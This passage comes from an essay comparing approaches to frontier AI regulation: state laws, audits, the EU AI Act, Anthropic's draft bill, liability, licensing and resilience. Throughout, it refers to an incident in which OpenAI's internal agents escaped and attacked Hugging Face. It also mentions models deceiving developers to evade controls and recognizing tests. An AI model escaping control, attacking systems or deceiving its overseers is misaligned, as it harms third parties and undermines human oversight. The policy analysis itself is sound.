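The definition of a critical incident in California's SB 53 leaves out many near misses. Most of its categories require an injury, a death or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, so lawyers could argue over whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. The state also keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymized summaries.

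Near misses are especially valuable when disasters are rare. Airlines, for example, learned about engines by counting shutdowns that hurt nobody. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log their incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). SB 53 requires an incident report but leaves the developer to find the cause.

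Another weakness of safety frameworks is that developers write their own. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticized Anthropic for adding a separate framework for regulatory compliance that was weaker than its existing safety policy and had no binding rules on how it used models internally. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. When a company can be fined for breaking a promise, its lawyers have good reason to recommend a weaker one. The lack of binding rules on internal use is important because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still internal to OpenAI when they escaped.

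Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Annual audits make more sense for checking a company's monitoring, security and testing, which last longer than any model. They would be too slow for checking individual models, since a developer may release and retire several between audits. METR (2026) likewise considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessing one model at its release. But auditors will need evidence that developers would rather keep secret, and METR's experience suggests that the public may not see much of it.

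The EU has the strongest powers of the four. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. These powers resemble the FAA's power to ground an aircraft, and the grounding of the 737 MAX accounted for most of what its crashes cost Boeing. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that the exemption covered its July test, while a regulator could answer that the test reached other people's computers.

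### Which developers supported the laws

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He lists this and the company's strict safeguards against the use of its models for biological weapons among decisions that were commercially costly. Such safeguards mostly protect people who are not customers. If his account is right, a developer will sometimes accept commercial costs to provide protection that it cannot sell.

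In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, OpenAI proposed that the state treat developers as compliant with its rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU code, which explains how to comply with the AI Act, but Meta refused. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for New York's law when the governor signed it in December 2025, while calling for a national one.

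A developer that already publishes a framework loses little when the law requires its rivals to publish one too. Aircraft makers had a similar interest in the 1926 law that regulated barnstormers. But companies also try to influence how strict the rules will be, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it gave members of Congress a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill.

The draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Registered evaluators would examine developers and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators,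 as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also override some state laws. A court could halt a model for 45 days (Rijo, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, 2026).

Requiring an imminent risk would make it hard to act when the danger is uncertain. Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide only because Merrell had to prove it safe, whereas a rule like the one in Anthropic's draft would have required her to prove it dangerous. A 45-day halt may also be too short to find an unfamiliar fault, since ten weeks on the ground were not enough after the first Comet crash.

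Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress. He argued that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs answered that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company then said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

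Other federal proposals combine new duties with limits on the states. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in June 2026 would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers but freeze state laws on AI development for three years.

### Liability and insurance first

The law professor Gabriel Weil would rely mainly on the courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to carry insurance and pay for the harm they cause, even if they were careful. Because no court could collect damages for a catastrophe, he would impose large punitive damages in smaller cases where the same carelessness could have led to a disaster.

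Suppose that a developer's practices have a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, which it can pay for, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, which it can't. The expected loss from the disaster is $100 million a year. For the developer to face that cost through the smaller cases, the punitive damages P would have to satisfy

0.01 × P = $100 million

so P is $10 billion, or 100 times the compensation. A company worth $1 billion could not pay it. A much larger one could, but the U.S. Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In the Pinto case, Grimshaw's final punitive award was less than one and a half times his compensation.

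Weil's proposal works well when models change rapidly, because courts do not have to approve each change and developers can choose their own precautions. It works less well if the first serious failure is the disaster itself, since there would be no smaller case in which a court could punish the developer. Insurers would face a similar problem, with little accident history to show which precautions deserve a lower premium.

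Liability is even harder to enforce when other people misuse a model. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm. A court may disagree if the misuse was foreseeable, but a small developer that has given its model away may be unable to pay damages. OpenAI cannot blame a third party over Hugging Face, because the agents were OpenAI's own.

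### Licensing before release

Under a licensing system, a developer would have to satisfy a regulator before releasing a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed safety standards for the most capable models, with registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building. It suggested that governments might also require a licence to release such models, and possibly to develop them. Licensing would put the burden of proof on the company and could prevent harm too large for any firm to compensate.

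Frequent releases would make it difficult for a regulator to approve each model before launch. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol one week after GPT-6 Sol. A regulator that took 60 days, as the FDA could under the 1938 drug law, would have approved GPT-6 Sol long after its replacement was ready. Regulators could instead license the developer and review a model only when its abilities had increased substantially. They would then have to decide which changes were substantial, a decision that Boeing and the FAA got wrong with the 737 MAX.

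Regulators would also have little experience of each model in use, even if millions of people used it. Suppose that a model completes n tasks in a month without causing a disaster. By the rule of three, the chance of a disaster could still be as high as 3/n per task. At the same level of use, the number of disasters that could be expected each month is up to

n × 3/n = 3

A month without a disaster cannot rule out a rate of three disasters a month, however heavily the model is used, because the number of uses, n, cancels out. Ruling out more than one disaster a century would take 300 disaster-free years of the same model at the same level of use, and developers replace their models within months. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of flights because, as Downer argues, aircraft makers change their designs slowly. AI regulators would have to rely much more on near misses, on tests that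 a model may recognize as tests, and on arguments about why a system should be safe.

A licence for release would also come too late to prevent accidents during development, like the one at Hugging Face. To cover those, a regulator would have to supervise training and internal testing. And once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, no regulator can recall every copy.

### Resilience and institutional reform

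In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put less weight on controlling the models. They expect highly capable AI to remain widely available, so they want several kinds of defence, with aligned models as only one of them. They consider resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence and want it to become central. They also want to reform institutions instead of protecting them from change. For example, they ask how drug testing could become faster and more efficient, since AI may discover drugs more quickly than trials can test them.

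The earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives an example of why defences outside the model matter. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. An email filter has a better chance of catching the fraud, and it works whichever model wrote the message.

This approach handles misuse and rapid releases better than either liability or licensing. A hospital with secure computers and good backups is safer from attack whether the attacker uses this month's model, an older one or none. The approach can also reduce harm that no developer could afford to compensate for.

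But resilience moves much of the cost from developers to the people they might harm. Hugging Face has a commercial reason to strengthen its security because its customers want their data protected. Disease surveillance and a more reliable power grid protect everyone, so no single customer has much reason to pay for them, and governments would have to fund much of that work. Some disasters might also be too large or too sudden for any society to withstand.

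Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, because people and organizations change more slowly than the technology. But many of the defences they want depend on those same organizations. A criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need years to replace its computer systems.
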